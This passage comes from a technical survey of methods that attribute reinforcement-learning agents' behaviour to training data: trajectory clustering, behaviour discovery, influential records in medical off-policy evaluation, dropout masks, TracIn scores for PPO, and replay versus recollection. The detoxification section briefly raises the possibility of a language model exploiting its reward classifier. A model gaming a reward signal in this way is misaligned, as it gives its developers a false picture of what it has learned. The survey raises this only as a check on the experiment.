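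| 2 | 66.7 | 92.3% | 1.00 | 4.0% |

The explanation policies disagreed with the original agent in about nine states out of ten, whichever cluster was left out of the training data. Seaquest has 18 actions, so two agents choosing at random would disagree about 94 per cent of the time. Perhaps many actions in Seaquest are almost equally good, so that any retraining changes most of the agent's choices. This seems more likely than every cluster being essential to nearly every decision. To check, one could retrain on all the data with a different random seed, or without a random group of trajectories the same size as a cluster, and count how many actions change.

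The attributions also follow the data distance closely. Clusters 5 and 7 had the smallest distances and received over half of the attributions, although removing either slightly raised the expected return. Removing cluster 3 cut the expected return from 86.0 to 3.0, but the method attributed only 3.2 per cent of decisions to it. The data distance was meant to break ties, but in Seaquest it seems to have affected the attributions more than the agent's behaviour did.

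The researchers repeated the Seaquest analysis with another training algorithm and found similar shares, which they interpret as a sign of reliability. But the data distances depend only on the data, so they were the same both times and would tend to produce similar shares anyway. The two tables also list disagreement rates that are identical to four decimal places. This is very unlikely for separately trained agents and is probably a copying error.

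The grid-world results are more convincing. Each explanation policy disagreed with the original in only 2 to 14 per cent of states, so removing a cluster had a limited effect on particular decisions.

### What people thought of the trajectories

In one task of a study, ten people who understood the grid world chose the trajectory that best explained the agent's move. They picked one that the method had attributed 70 per cent of the time. In the example that Deshmukh and colleagues print, two of the four trajectories are attributed. If the task always had this mix, guessing would score 50 per cent, so 70 per cent from ten people on three examples is modest evidence.

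In another task, participants selected every trajectory that seemed relevant. On average, nine out of ten selected one of the attributed trajectories, but the other was selected no more often than a random one. The researchers interpret the disagreements as people failing to identify the real factors behind a decision. This assumes that the method had identified those factors correctly, but the study only tested whether its explanations were plausible.

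Attempts to reproduce the work had mixed results. Abdel Sadek and colleagues only partly confirmed the claims about the method itself, such as the claim that distant trajectories influence decisions. Their study with 20 people did not support the claim that people correctly identify the attributed trajectories. Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, concluded that the method is effective, but their larger human study suggested that its explanations are harder to interpret in more complex environments.

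### When a cluster mixes several behaviours

A single game of Seaquest may include chasing an enemy, surfacing for oxygen and running into another submarine. If removing a cluster of such games changes one of the agent's moves, it is hard to know which part of the games mattered. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore attribute actions to *behaviours*, shorter stretches in which the agent does one kind of thing. They criticise earlier methods for treating a trajectory as a single unit. The criticism is not quite fair to Deshmukh and colleagues, who did so only in the grid world. Still, cutting a game every 30 steps can split a manoeuvre in two.

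The method of Rishav and colleagues finds the boundaries between behaviours from the data. A neural network converts each stretch of states and actions into a vector, then replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a learned list of 16 or 128 codes. It learns codes from which it can predict the states that follow. The method then links codes that often follow each other or have similar vectors, and divides the resulting graph into groups. Each group is a behaviour, and the behaviour label can change at any step of a trajectory.

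In a small grid with lava and two goals, this produced 12 groups, including crossing lava, approaching a goal and getting stuck at a wall. Several others were just kinds of exploration or transition. The researchers adjusted the balance between the two types of link until people could interpret the groups, so the sensible names many groups have are not independent evidence that the method found real units of behaviour.

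To attribute an action, the researchers train a separate model to imitate each behaviour, then find the model that acts most like the agent. When there is a fixed set of actions, they choose the behaviour $k$ with the smallest cross-entropy:

$$k^* = \arg\min_k \left(-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln p_k(a \mid s)\right)$$

Here $p_k$ gives the imitating model's probability for each action. The sum is smallest when that model assigns high probability to the actions the agent prefers.

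This avoids retraining the agent without each behaviour, but the method only finds behaviour in the training data that resembles the agent's action. It doesn't test whether the agent learned the action from that behaviour. The difference matters most when the agent has learned what to avoid. Deshmukh and colleagues attributed a downward move in one cell to a trajectory that ended in lava, presumably because it taught the agent to stay away. Rishav and colleagues' method would be unlikely to select that behaviour, because a model that imitates it would step towards the lava.

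The paper reports that the attributions had "high accuracy" but gives no figure. It is unclear what a figure would measure, since nobody knows the correct attribution for these agents. The printed examples, such as a running robot matched with recorded running, look reasonable, but they show only that the matched behaviours look alike.

### Records behind an estimate of a policy's worth

Hospitals cannot safely evaluate a treatment policy by trying it on patients, so researchers estimate its value from records of what doctors did. This is called *off-policy evaluation* because the data comes from a different policy. A few unusual or incorrect records can distort the estimate. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) identifies the records that most affect the estimate so that an expert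 can check them.

Their measure is the leave-one-out effect of record $j$ on the policy's estimated value $\hat v$:

$$I_j = \hat v_{-j} - \hat v$$

A record's influence is the size of this change divided by the size of the original estimate, expressed as a percentage. The researchers flag any record with an influence above 5 per cent.

In the version they tested most, the estimated value of an action is an average over similar records. Suppose $N$ records begin in similar states with the same action. Record $k$ contributes $y_k = r_k + \gamma \hat q'_k$, where $r_k$ is its reward and $\hat q'_k$ is the estimated value of following the policy from its next state. If the average is $\hat q$, removing record $j$ changes it by

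$$\frac{N\hat q - y_j}{N-1} - \hat q = \frac{\hat q - y_j}{N-1}.$$

If five records average 10, removing one with a result of −10 raises the average by 20/4, or 5. With 50 records, the same removal would raise the average by only 0.41. A record is therefore most influential when it has few neighbours and an unusual result.

The change also spreads to earlier states. If other records lead to a state whose estimate used record $j$, their values change too, and so do the values of the records that lead to them. Each estimate is a weighted sum of rewards, so one can calculate the weights once and use them to work out the whole effect. Let $\Phi_{ik}$ be the weight of reward $k$ in the estimate for record $i$, and let $N_i$ and $N'_k$ be the numbers of records averaged at the start of record $i$ and at the next state of record $k$. Then

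$$I_{i,j} = \frac{\hat q_i - y_j}{N_i - 1} + \sum_k \gamma\, \Phi_{ik}\, \frac{\hat q'_k - y_j}{N'_k - 1}.$$

The first term applies only if record $j$ is a neighbour of record $i$, and the sum covers the records whose next-state estimate uses record $j$. If record $j$ is the only neighbour of one of those next states, removing it drops the estimate for that state to zero, so the last fraction needs a different form. Averaging $I_{i,j}$ over the starting states gives the influence of record $j$ on the value of the whole policy, without refitting for each record.

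In a cancer simulator, the researchers evaluated a policy of giving chemotherapy for 15 months and then stopping. With plenty of data, the method flagged nothing, and the estimate was within 1 per cent of the true value. With less data, the error was 38 per cent, and the method found an influential sequence that led to a state with no similar records. This was enough to show, without an expert, that the data could not support an evaluation. In two other cases, an expert could have told typical patients from extreme outliers, and the estimates were wrong by 8 and 23 per cent respectively.

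### Two errors in the intensive care records

The medical example concerned intensive care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy recommended the most common treatment among the 50 most similar recorded situations, choosing from four dose levels of fluids and four of drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers used 346 patient trajectories to build the policy and another 346, containing 6,863 records, to evaluate it.

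The method flagged six records for an intensive care doctor to review. One of them changed the estimate by 29 per cent. It showed a large, untreated drop in blood pressure in a patient who was alert and had normal urine output. The doctor concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief drop of no clinical importance. When the researchers replaced the reading with the patient's previous normal one, the record no longer had a large influence.

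In another flagged record, the patient suddenly became less conscious and the blood pressure got worse, but treatment appeared only at the next time step. The doctor attributed the delay to an error in the recorded times. Moving two fluid treatments one step earlier removed the excess influence here too.

These findings are useful because six records are few enough for a busy doctor to check. The corrections still involve some judgement. If the low reading was a real but harmless drop, replacing it removed a true observation. Checking only influential records can also miss errors elsewhere, including many small ones that together distort the estimate.

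The method explains an estimate of how good the policy is, not the actions the policy recommends. In this example, the policy was not trained on the flagged records, because they came from patients whose data the researchers had held out for evaluation. Correcting those records changes the estimate but not the recommendations.

A trajectory's influence on the estimate of a policy's value also depends on the estimation method. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three other estimators to the same cancer data, the set of the five most influential trajectories was different for each one.

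### Removing experiences with a mask

Many agents that learn online store their past experiences in a *replay buffer* and repeatedly train on samples from it. Hiraoka and colleagues estimate how these experiences affect the agent's performance without retraining it. Their method, PIToD, builds on *dropout*, which switches off parts of a neural network during training.

Each experience $e_i$ gets a fixed random mask $m_i$ of ones and zeros. Whenever training uses that experience, it updates only the parts of the network marked 1. The flipped mask, $w_i = 1 - m_i$, selects the other parts, which the experience has never directly updated. Running the agent with only those parts gives an estimate of how it would perform without the experience:

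$$\text{influence of } e_i \approx L(Q_{w_i}, \pi_{w_i}) - L(Q, \pi)$$

Here $L$ is any measure of performance, $Q$ is the network that estimates action values and $\pi$ is the policy network. For example, if $L$ is the return and the flipped network gets 900 while the full network gets 1,000, the estimated influence is −100, so the experience appears to have been helpful. But the flipped network is about half the size of the full one, which could account for some of the difference. A second version of the estimate therefore compares the flipped network with the half that learned from the experience.

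An experience can still affect its flipped network indirectly. Suppose a network has four units and experience A updates units 1 and 2, so A's flipped network contains units 3 and 4. Experience B then updates units 1 and 3. B's updates depend on the output of unit 1, which A has already changed, so A can affect unit 3 through B. Hiraoka and colleagues prove that an experience does not affect its flipped network, but they assume that other experiences have a negligible influence on the network's masked part. When many experiences share the same units, this assumption is probably at best approximately true.

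### Cost and checks

In practice, the researchers estimate the influence of groups of 5,000 experiences. Their figure of about 462 days for leave-one-out retraining of the humanoid robot is based on one retraining per group. One retraining per experience would take about 5,000 times as long, or more than 6,000 years. PIToD took about 39 hours. However, it needs the masks from the start of training, so it cannot explain an agent already trained without them.

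Hiraoka and colleagues checked the influence estimates by measuring *self-influence*, the effect of an experience on how well the agent handles that experience. The network that trained on it should usually do better than the flipped network, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance. For estimates of action values, this held for more than 90 per cent of experiences in all four simulated robot tasks. For the policy, it held for more than 70 per cent in Hopper (a one-legged robot), more than 80 per cent in two other tasks and more than 90 per cent in Humanoid.

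The masks therefore separate what different parts of the network learned. But the check covers only whether an effect is positive or negative for the experience itself. It doesn't show that the method correctly estimates how the agent's return would change after real retraining, because the researchers estimated how long leave-one-out would take but did not run it.

They also used the masks to improve agents that had learned badly. In each task, they trained ten agents, selected the two with the worst results, and switched to the flipped mask that improved performance most. In Hopper, the average return rose from about 1,000 to over 3,000. In Humanoid, the error in the estimated action values fell from about 30 to 20.

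Some of the experiences that seemed to lower the return in Hopper showed the robot stumbling or falling. However, the D'BEAST driving agent failed without bad experiences, so they are not always harmful. The experiences that made value estimates worse tended to be old, which fits other evidence that agents can overfit to what they learned first.

It is less certain that deleting harmful experiences caused the improvement. The search tries a different half of the network for each group of experiences and keeps the half that performs best. That selection could help a badly trained agent even if the masks had nothing to do with the experiences. A fair comparison would try the same number of random masks unconnected to any experience. A more direct test would be to retrain without the group the method picked, which would need only one extra run per agent.

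### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in what they explain as well as in what they remove.

| Method | What it removes | What it explains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshmukh and colleagues | A cluster of trajectories or segments | One action | One full retraining per cluster |
| Rishav and colleagues | Nothing | One action, by similarity | One imitating model per behaviour |
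| Gottesman and colleagues | One record | The estimated value of a policy | A formula, with no refitting |
| Hiraoka and colleagues | A group of 5,000 experiences | Return, or error in value estimates | One training run with masks, plus test runs |

Retraining without a cluster of trajectories is the closest test of what an agent learned from that cluster, but only if one also measures how much retraining alone changes the agent. PIToD could probably explain single actions too, if $L$ were the probability of an action in a given state instead of the return. The estimate would still cover thousands of experiences, so a developer would have to search the group for the ones that mattered.

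Since 2025, researchers have mostly looked for other measures instead of settling whether the removal methods give correct answers. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) calculates a trajectory's importance from the agent's value function. This can show where the agent expects its choices to matter, but a trajectory can be important in that sense without having affected what the agent learned. Hu and colleagues use gradients to score the training records of agents trained with PPO, so single records can be examined without retraining.

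## Attributing actions to the latest training round

An agent that gathers its own training data changes that data as it learns. If a CoinRun agent learns to jump in its third round of training, it will jump more in the fourth, so the records it collects will be different. Influence functions and TracIn do not account for this effect on later data.

Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by explaining one round of PPO at a time. No new records arrive while the algorithm updates the network, so during each update the agent learns from a fixed data set, the buffer of records it has just collected. The researchers can then ask which of these records moved the policy towards a certain action. Rege shows that the difference between replaying old data and gathering new data matters over a whole training run, but it does not arise within a single update. The drawback is that the method does not account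 for a record's effect on later rounds.

### Two targets and one score

Write $\theta^{(k)}$ for the parameters at the start of round $k$ and $\hat A$ for a record's advantage estimate. PPO adjusts $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho\,\hat A,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\theta^{(k)}}(a \mid s)}.$$

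The ratio $\rho$ measures how much the action's probability has changed since the round began, and the average is over a batch of records. PPO's clip function limits the incentive to change an action's probability within a round. Once a record's ratio leaves the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ in the direction its advantage estimate favours, its gradient becomes zero and the record no longer contributes to the policy update.

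To explain an action, the researchers use the log probability of that action as the target:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

They also want to know which records help the agent to perform well. Expected return would be the natural target, but it depends on which states the agent visits, and these change with the policy. Returns also vary a lot from one play to the next. The researchers therefore use a stand-in:

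$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat A_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

It increases when the policy makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. The average is over the $n$ records in the buffer, which stay the same throughout the update and already have advantage estimates $\hat A_i$.

The influence score of record $z_i$ is TracIn's sum of gradient products, taken over the steps of one round that used the record:

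$$I_i = \sum_{j:\, z_i \in \mathcal{B}_j} \nabla_\theta f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_j, z_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ are the parameters just before step $j$ of the round, and $\mathcal{B}_j$ is the batch for that step. In the game and robot experiments, the buffer held 2,048 records and the algorithm went through it ten times in batches of 64, so each round had 320 steps and each record was used in ten of them.

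The signs are easy to get wrong. TracIn is usually written for a loss, where a positive product means that the record lowered $f$. PPO maximises its objective, so each step follows the gradient, and a positive product means that the record raised $f$. A positive action score therefore marks a record that made the action more likely. Most software implements PPO by minimising the negative of the objective. Anyone who computes the scores from that loss has to reverse their signs, or the most helpful records will appear to be the most harmful.

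### A two-parameter example

Suppose a driving agent can slow down or keep its speed. It slows down with probability $\sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_2 c)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $c$ is 1 when the car is tailing another and 0 on an open road. The parameter $\theta_1$ is a general tendency to slow down, and $\theta_2$ is an extra tendency when tailing. Both start at 0, so the agent initially slows down half the time in both situations.

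At the start of the round, $\rho$ is 1, so a record's PPO gradient is its advantage estimate multiplied by the gradient of the log probability of its action. The log-probability gradient is $(0.5,\, 0.5c)$ for slowing down and $(-0.5,\, -0.5c)$ for keeping speed. The target for "slow down when tailing", where $c$ is 1, therefore has the gradient $(0.5, 0.5)$. The table gives the scores for the first step.

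| Record | Advantage estimate | PPO gradient | Action score | Return score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailing, slowed down | +4 | (2, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| Tailing, kept speed | −4 | (2, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| Open road, slowed down | +2 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Open road, kept speed | +2 | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | −1 |

For example, the first record's action score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The agent learned as much about slowing down from keeping speed with a bad result as from slowing down with a good one. The average of the four PPO gradients is (1, 1), so a step of size 0.1 raises both parameters to 0.1. The action scores sum to 4, so the predicted rise in log probability is 0.1 × 4/4 = 0.1. The actual rise is 0.095, and the agent now slows down 55 per cent of the time when tailing.

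At the start of the round, the gradient of the return target equals the average PPO gradient of the buffer, here (1, 1). A record therefore gets a negative return score, and counts as "harmful", if its gradient points against that average, even if the record is accurate. On the open road, the agent chooses both actions equally often, so their true advantages must cancel out and the two estimates of +2 cannot both be right. Slowing down for no reason is presumably the mistake, but the record of keeping speed gets the negative score because most of the buffer favours slowing down and the two situations share a parameter.

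### Records with wrong advantage estimates

The records with the most negative return scores often had wrong advantage estimates. In rounds 2, 5 and 10 of training on Frozen Lake, Hu and colleagues found that these records included moves away from the goal with positive estimates and moves towards it with negative ones. In a MiniGrid puzzle, some of these records had positive estimates even though the agent turned or walked away from the goal.

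To check the estimates in Frozen Lake, the researchers compared them with averages over many plays from the same state and action. Helpful records were the ones whose estimates agreed with the averages. Many of the most harmful records had an estimate with the wrong sign, and the errors also tended to be large. The plot orders the records from most to least helpful, and the product of the two advantages has a strong negative correlation with this rank. The paper describes it as a correlation with influence, but that would mean that accurate records were the harmful ones.

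If wrong estimates make records harmful, removing records with wrong estimates should help as much as removing records with negative influence scores. This held in Frozen Lake, where both approaches learned at nearly the same speed. In MiniGrid, removing records whose estimates seemed wrong made learning worse than standard PPO. The researchers suggest that the agent rarely visits the same state twice in MiniGrid, which makes the averages unreliable, or that the influence scores capture other kinds of harm. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so the evidence that wrong estimates are the main problem comes mostly from one small grid, Frozen Lake.

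### How a driving habit formed

The action target can show how a habit develops. In Highway, a driving simulator, the agent has to drive fast without hitting other cars. The researchers chose a state in which it was tailing another car and tracked which records did most to make it slow down there. Those records changed in three phases.

In the first phase, the top records were those in which the agent slowed down with a positive advantage estimate or took another action with a negative one, and the situation hardly mattered. The top records in the second phase followed the same pattern but came from situations like the target state, with another car close in front. By the third phase, learning had nearly finished, most scores were close to zero, and the top records had no clear pattern.

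The researchers measured this change with the *roughness* of the scores:

$$\text{roughness} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(u_i - u_j)^2$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of record $i$ divided by the largest score in the round, the weight $w_{ij}$ is higher the more similar two records are, and $W$ is the sum of all the weights. Two similar records with scores of 1.0 and 0.2 contribute a squared difference of 0.64, while scores of 1.0 and 0.9 contribute 0.01. Roughness is therefore low when similar records have similar influence. In Highway, roughness was high in the first phase, fell sharply in the second and stayed low in the third. The same happened in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height.

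The first phase partly results from the formula. A record's gradient contains its advantage estimate, so a rewarded example of the same action will tend to score positively whenever the network treats the two states alike. The change in which states matter is more informative, and the researchers reasonably interpret it as the agent learning to generalise across similar situations. But the roughness measure defines similarity using the fully trained network, so roughness could fall simply because the network is becoming more like its final version. The measure also divides every score by the largest one, so one extreme record can make all the others look alike. Shuffling the scores among the records and recalculating the roughness would show how much of the drop depends on similarity.

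The third phase makes a finished agent harder to explain, because the latest round produced the final policy but its scores are mostly noise. To find out when the agent learned to slow down, a developer would need the buffers and parameters from earlier rounds, and would have to look for the rounds in which the probability of slowing down rose most. *BXRL* (2026) proposes something similar for behaviours that span many states, adding up scores over time to show when a behaviour emerged.

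### Removing the harmful records

If the return scores identify harmful records, training without those records should work better. Hu and colleagues first tested this in single rounds by removing records with negative return scores, repeating the update from the same starting parameters, and comparing the resulting policies. Filtering usually improved the return, while removing a similar number of random records usually reduced it. One exception was round 9 in Highway, where standard PPO was getting worse. The score compares each record with the average of the buffer, so one would expect it to be unreliable when that average points in the wrong direction.

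*Iterative influence-based filtering* (IIF) applies the filter in every round. To save time, it computes each score only once, at the start of the round. It then discards a chosen share of the records with negative scores. Across six environments, IIF needed 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds than standard PPO to reach the same performance. The results are averages over three random seeds.

The researchers tried several shares in each environment and reported the best, so a new user should probably expect somewhat smaller gains. The table gives the average reduction in training rounds for four of the environments.

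| Share of negative records removed | Frozen Lake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23.5% | 29.2% | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| 25% | 30.5% | 35.1% | 60.3% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 67.0% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 32.7% | 35.0% | 75.4% | 8.9% |

Removing negative records sped up learning on average at every share tested, so the benefit does not depend on finding exactly the right share. The share mattered most in Lunar Lander, where removing all the negative records gave less than a third of the benefit of removing an eighth of them. The researchers conclude that removing all of them is often a poor choice, although it was the best choice in MiniGrid on this measure.

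They also used IIF to make a language model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, less toxic. In each of 109 rounds, the model continued 256 short prompts, and a classifier rewarded it for harmless text. The unit of attribution was a whole continuation instead of a single action, so they changed the return target to use the log probability of the full text and the advantage estimate at its last token. With the original target, IIF improved quickly at first but ended no better than standard PPO.

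IIF discarded about half of the continuations in each round, which cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. It reached a better final result in about half as many rounds, so the total runtime fell about fourfold. Discarding any half of the data would have saved a similar amount of time per round, so only the reduction in rounds is evidence that the scores are useful. A second classifier measured toxicity on different prompts, which makes it less likely that the model had just learned to exploit the first classifier.

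A later comparison, by a team that includes several of the same researchers, found smaller savings in time. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested IIF with a version of PPO that uses a penalty instead of clipping. IIF needed 14 to 47 per cent less experience than standard training in six environments, but took 10 and 33 per cent longer in two of them. In the paper's detoxification test, IIF was only slightly faster than standard training. That test discarded just 10 per cent of the data and used different settings, so the result doesn't contradict the fourfold figure, but it does suggest that the figure depends heavily on the set-up.

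### What better training shows about an explanation

Filtering tests only the return target, whereas an explanation of why the agent slowed down uses the action target. IIF also removes many records at once and scores them only at the start of the round, so its success does not establish the influence of any single record over the whole update.

Some of the faster learning could come from a larger effective step size rather than from identifying bad records. Removing gradients that point against the average makes the total larger in the average direction. In the driving example, the four gradients add up to (4, 4), and the first three alone add up to (5, 4). Removing random records usually makes the total smaller, so the random baseline doesn't rule this out. A fairer comparison would be standard PPO with a step size tuned as carefully as the share of records to remove.

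More direct evidence supports the return scores. Liu and colleagues removed records, repeated the training with all later data held fixed, and found that TracIn scores correlated highly with the actual change in the return target over one round, but much more weakly over several rounds. The action score uses the same formula with a different target, so there is good reason to expect it to work within a round too, but this still needs to be tested separately.

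One could run such a test by removing the top records for slowing down, repeating the round with the same random seed, and checking whether the agent becomes less likely to slow down. An update in Highway takes about 3.3 seconds, so repeating it without each of the 2,048 records in turn would take under two hours. Removing the top records should also have a larger effect than removing the same number chosen by a simpler rule, such as having a large gradient. This comparison matters because in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026), ranking training steps by gradient size alone did as well as or better than targeted scores in two of three runs with a language model.

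Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. For example, a score of 2 for slowing down does not mean that the agent would have kept its speed without the record. They attribute this partly to TracIn and mainly to the difficulty of following a record's effects through the data the agent gathers later.

They also acknowledge that the formula assumes plain gradient descent. They used it in most of the game environments but trained the language model and a simulated walking robot with Adam, which adapts the step size separately for each parameter. These different step sizes can change which record matters more. With the target gradient (0.5, 0.5), a record with the gradient (3, 0) scores 1.5 and one with the gradient (1, 1) scores 1. If Adam took steps ten times as large in the second parameter, the effects would be 1.5 and 5.5. Filtering still helped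 in both experiments with Adam, so the approximation seems good enough for improving training, but it is riskier for ranking individual records.

The records can also be compared with data from outside the buffer. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) filters a language model's training data with similar scores, but takes the direction of improvement from a separate set of answers that people preferred, which avoids judging the records against the buffer's own average.

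### Whether a record's value depends on the algorithm

These scores depend on PPO as well as on the records. With a tighter clipping limit, for example, a record's gradient would become zero sooner and its score would usually be smaller. *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changing the algorithm also changes which kinds of trajectory are valuable.

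Their agent had to control a simple system described by two numbers. They recorded 50 trajectories and measured the value of each by its *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the performance after training on a set of trajectories $S$. One adds the trajectories in a random order and notes how much performance changes when trajectory $i$ joins the set $P_i$ of those already added. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

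$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\left[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\right]$$

Unlike leave-one-out, Shapley values give credit to repeated experiences. If two trajectories are nearly identical and either one alone raises performance from 0 to 10, each has a leave-one-out value of 0 but a Shapley value of 5.

With REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that follows, the more informative trajectories, meaning those that explore the system in every direction, tended to be less valuable. The correlation between information and value was −0.38. It became +0.29 when the researchers rescaled the states so that the two numbers describing each state had the same spread and were uncorrelated. These correlations reflect how trajectories ranked against each other, so the change in sign does not mean that individual trajectories went from harmful to helpful.

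Li and colleagues argue that informative trajectories produce less noisy gradients, and that noise helps REINFORCE escape from regions where learning stalls. Rescaling evens out the noise, so information matters more. The correlations fit this account, but 80 per cent of the evaluations used a single training step instead of 50. One step gives an agent little chance to escape from such a region, so the explanation is less certain than the change in sign. The result also comes from one small linear task and may not hold for PPO with a neural network, but it is still a good reason not to reuse a record's score with a different algorithm.

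The same study shows that removing low-value data can make an agent perform worse. With all 50 trajectories, the agent's return was about −16,000. Removing a random fifth of them lowered it to about −37,000, but removing the fifth with the lowest leave-one-out values lowered it to about −49,000, and removing the fifth with the lowest Shapley values lowered it to about −222,000. Both methods score trajectories one at a time, and a trajectory that adds little to the full set may become important once others like it are gone.

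## Influence across training rounds, when the agent creates its own data

Influence scores for a single round of PPO leave out a record's effect on the data the agent collects later. Exact replay of a table's log also leaves it out, because it keeps the later data unchanged. Two papers from 2026 study this effect and seem to disagree about how much it matters. Rege proves that this effect can make a helpful record look harmful, while Liu and colleagues find that their scores are usually about as accurate when they leave it out.

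### Replay and recollection

Suppose a developer wants to know how an agent would have turned out without one record from round 3 of its training. *Replay* repeats the training without that record and keeps all the later records unchanged. *Recollection* also removes the record, but lets the changed agent collect new data after round 3 and learn from it. The new data is partly random, so recollection can have many different outcomes, and the record's effect under recollection is the average change across all of them.

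In both cases the recorded event still takes place, such as a robot falling over, but the agent doesn't learn from it. Rege shows that when the later data do not depend on the agent, as in offline learning, recollection gives the same answer as replay averaged over the possible later data.

In Rege's account, three choices define an attribution question: the unit (what one removes), the target (what one measures afterwards), and what happens to later data. The table applies these choices to several methods.

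| Method | Unit | Later data | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irfan and colleagues | One or more bad experiences | Fixed log | The agent's choice in one state |
| Gottesman and colleagues | One record | Fixed data set | The estimated value of a policy |
| Hiraoka and colleagues | A group of stored experiences | Fixed buffer | Return, or error in value estimates |
| Hu and colleagues | One record from the latest round | None after that round | An action's probability, or a stand-in for return |
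| Rege | One record at one moment in training | Recollected | Performance of the final agent |
| Liu and colleagues | One use of a record in an update | Recollected | A stand-in for return several rounds later |

Two methods can give the same record different scores without either being wrong. For example, a record may make jumping more likely at the end of its own round but have no effect on the finished agent's return.

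### Two rounds with two arms

Rege illustrates the difference with a *bandit*, a learning problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms and has no changing state to keep track of. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent chooses arm 1 rather than arm 0, and let $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. After a reward $r$, the agent updates its policy by

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = \text{logit}(p) + \begin{cases} \eta\, w\, r / p & \text{if it chose arm 1} \\ -\eta\, w\, r / (1-p) & \text{if it chose arm 0.} \end{cases}$$

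Here $\eta$ is the step size and $w$ is the weight of the record, which is 1 in normal training and 0 if the agent does not learn from it. Dividing by the probability of the chosen arm makes the update larger when the choice was unlikely.

The following example is calculated from this rule and does not appear in the paper. Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 1, arm 0 always gives a reward of 0, the step size is 1, and the agent starts with $p = 0.5$. It chooses arm 1 in the first round, so the logit rises from 0 to 2 and $p$ rises to 0.88. It chooses arm 1 again in the second round, and $p$ rises to 0.96.

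| First update | Second choice | Probability of that choice | Final $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Arm 1 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Kept | Arm 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Left out | Arm 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Left out | Arm 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Replay keeps the second choice fixed, so leaving out the first update lowers the final probability of arm 1 by about 0.08, from 0.96 to 0.88. With recollection, the agent makes the second choice again, and without the first update it picks arm 1 only half the time. Leaving out that update therefore lowers the expected final probability by about 0.26, from 0.95 to 0.69.

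Part of this difference comes from using one particular log. If the agent had chosen arm 0 in the second round, replay would have shown a fall of 0.38. Averaged over both possible logs, the replay effect is a fall of 0.11. The other 0.15 of the difference arises because leaving out the first update makes the agent less likely to choose arm 1 and learn from it again.

Rege proves that the influence always splits in this way. If influence means the rate of change as one increases a record's weight, then

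$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{recollection}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{I}_{\text{replay}}\right] + \sum_c \dot{Q}(c)\, F(c).$$

The sum covers every possible future $c$, where a future is a sequence of later records. $F(c)$ is the final value of the target after that future, and $\dot{Q}(c)$ is the rate at which the future's probability changes with the record's weight. The sum is zero if the record does not affect the probability of any future, or if every future gives the same final value.

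### When replay points the wrong way

Replay can also give an influence with the wrong sign. Rege proves this for a two-round bandit with a different step size in each round. In a slightly simplified version of the proof's example, both arms always give a reward of 1, and $p$ starts at 0.25. In the first round, the agent chooses arm 1, and a step size of about 0.27 raises $p$ to 0.5. The step size in the second round is 1.5.

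If the agent chooses arm 1 again, $p$ ends at 0.953. Without the first update, $p$ is still 0.25 before the second choice. The same reward then causes an update twice as large and takes $p$ to 0.993, so on this log the first reward seems to have lowered the final probability of arm 1. Replay averaged over both possible second choices suggests the same, because leaving out the first update raises the final probability by about 0.02.

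But an agent that had not learned from the first reward would choose arm 1 in the second round only a quarter of the time. Otherwise it would choose arm 0, and $p$ would fall to about 0.04. When the second-round data is collected again, leaving out the first update therefore lowers the expected final probability of arm 1 from 0.50 to 0.28. The first reward made arm 1 more likely, and replay gives this effect the wrong sign.

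The main text of Rege's paper explains the reversal differently. There, an agent earns nothing from a poor arm and so shifts to the better one. This conflicts with the paper's update rule, under which a reward of zero changes nothing. The proof uses a rewarded choice, so it does not have this problem.

The example also needs very large steps, since a single reward doubles an arm's probability. Rege shows that with small steps, and with probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1, the gap between recollection and average replay is at most proportional to the square of the step size. The replay influence is proportional to the step size, so the gap shrinks relative to it as the steps get smaller.

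This reassurance weakens in long training runs, because the limit on the gap also grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds. With a step size of 0.001 and probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the limit is about 0.006 for ten remaining rounds and 0.6 for a hundred. The replay influence on the final probability is at most 0.0025 in both cases. The true gap may be much smaller than the limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that replay is accurate over a hundred rounds.

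### What the logs can reveal

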